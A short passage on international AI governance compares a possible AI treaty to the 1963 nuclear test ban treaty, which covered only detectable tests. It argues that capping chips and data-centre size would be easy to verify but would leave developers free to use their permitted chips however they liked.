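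Negotiators could also leave out whatever they can't agree to inspect, as the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty did. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests. An AI treaty on that model could limit the number of chips and the size of data centres. It would be much easier to verify, but developers could use their permitted chips however they liked.
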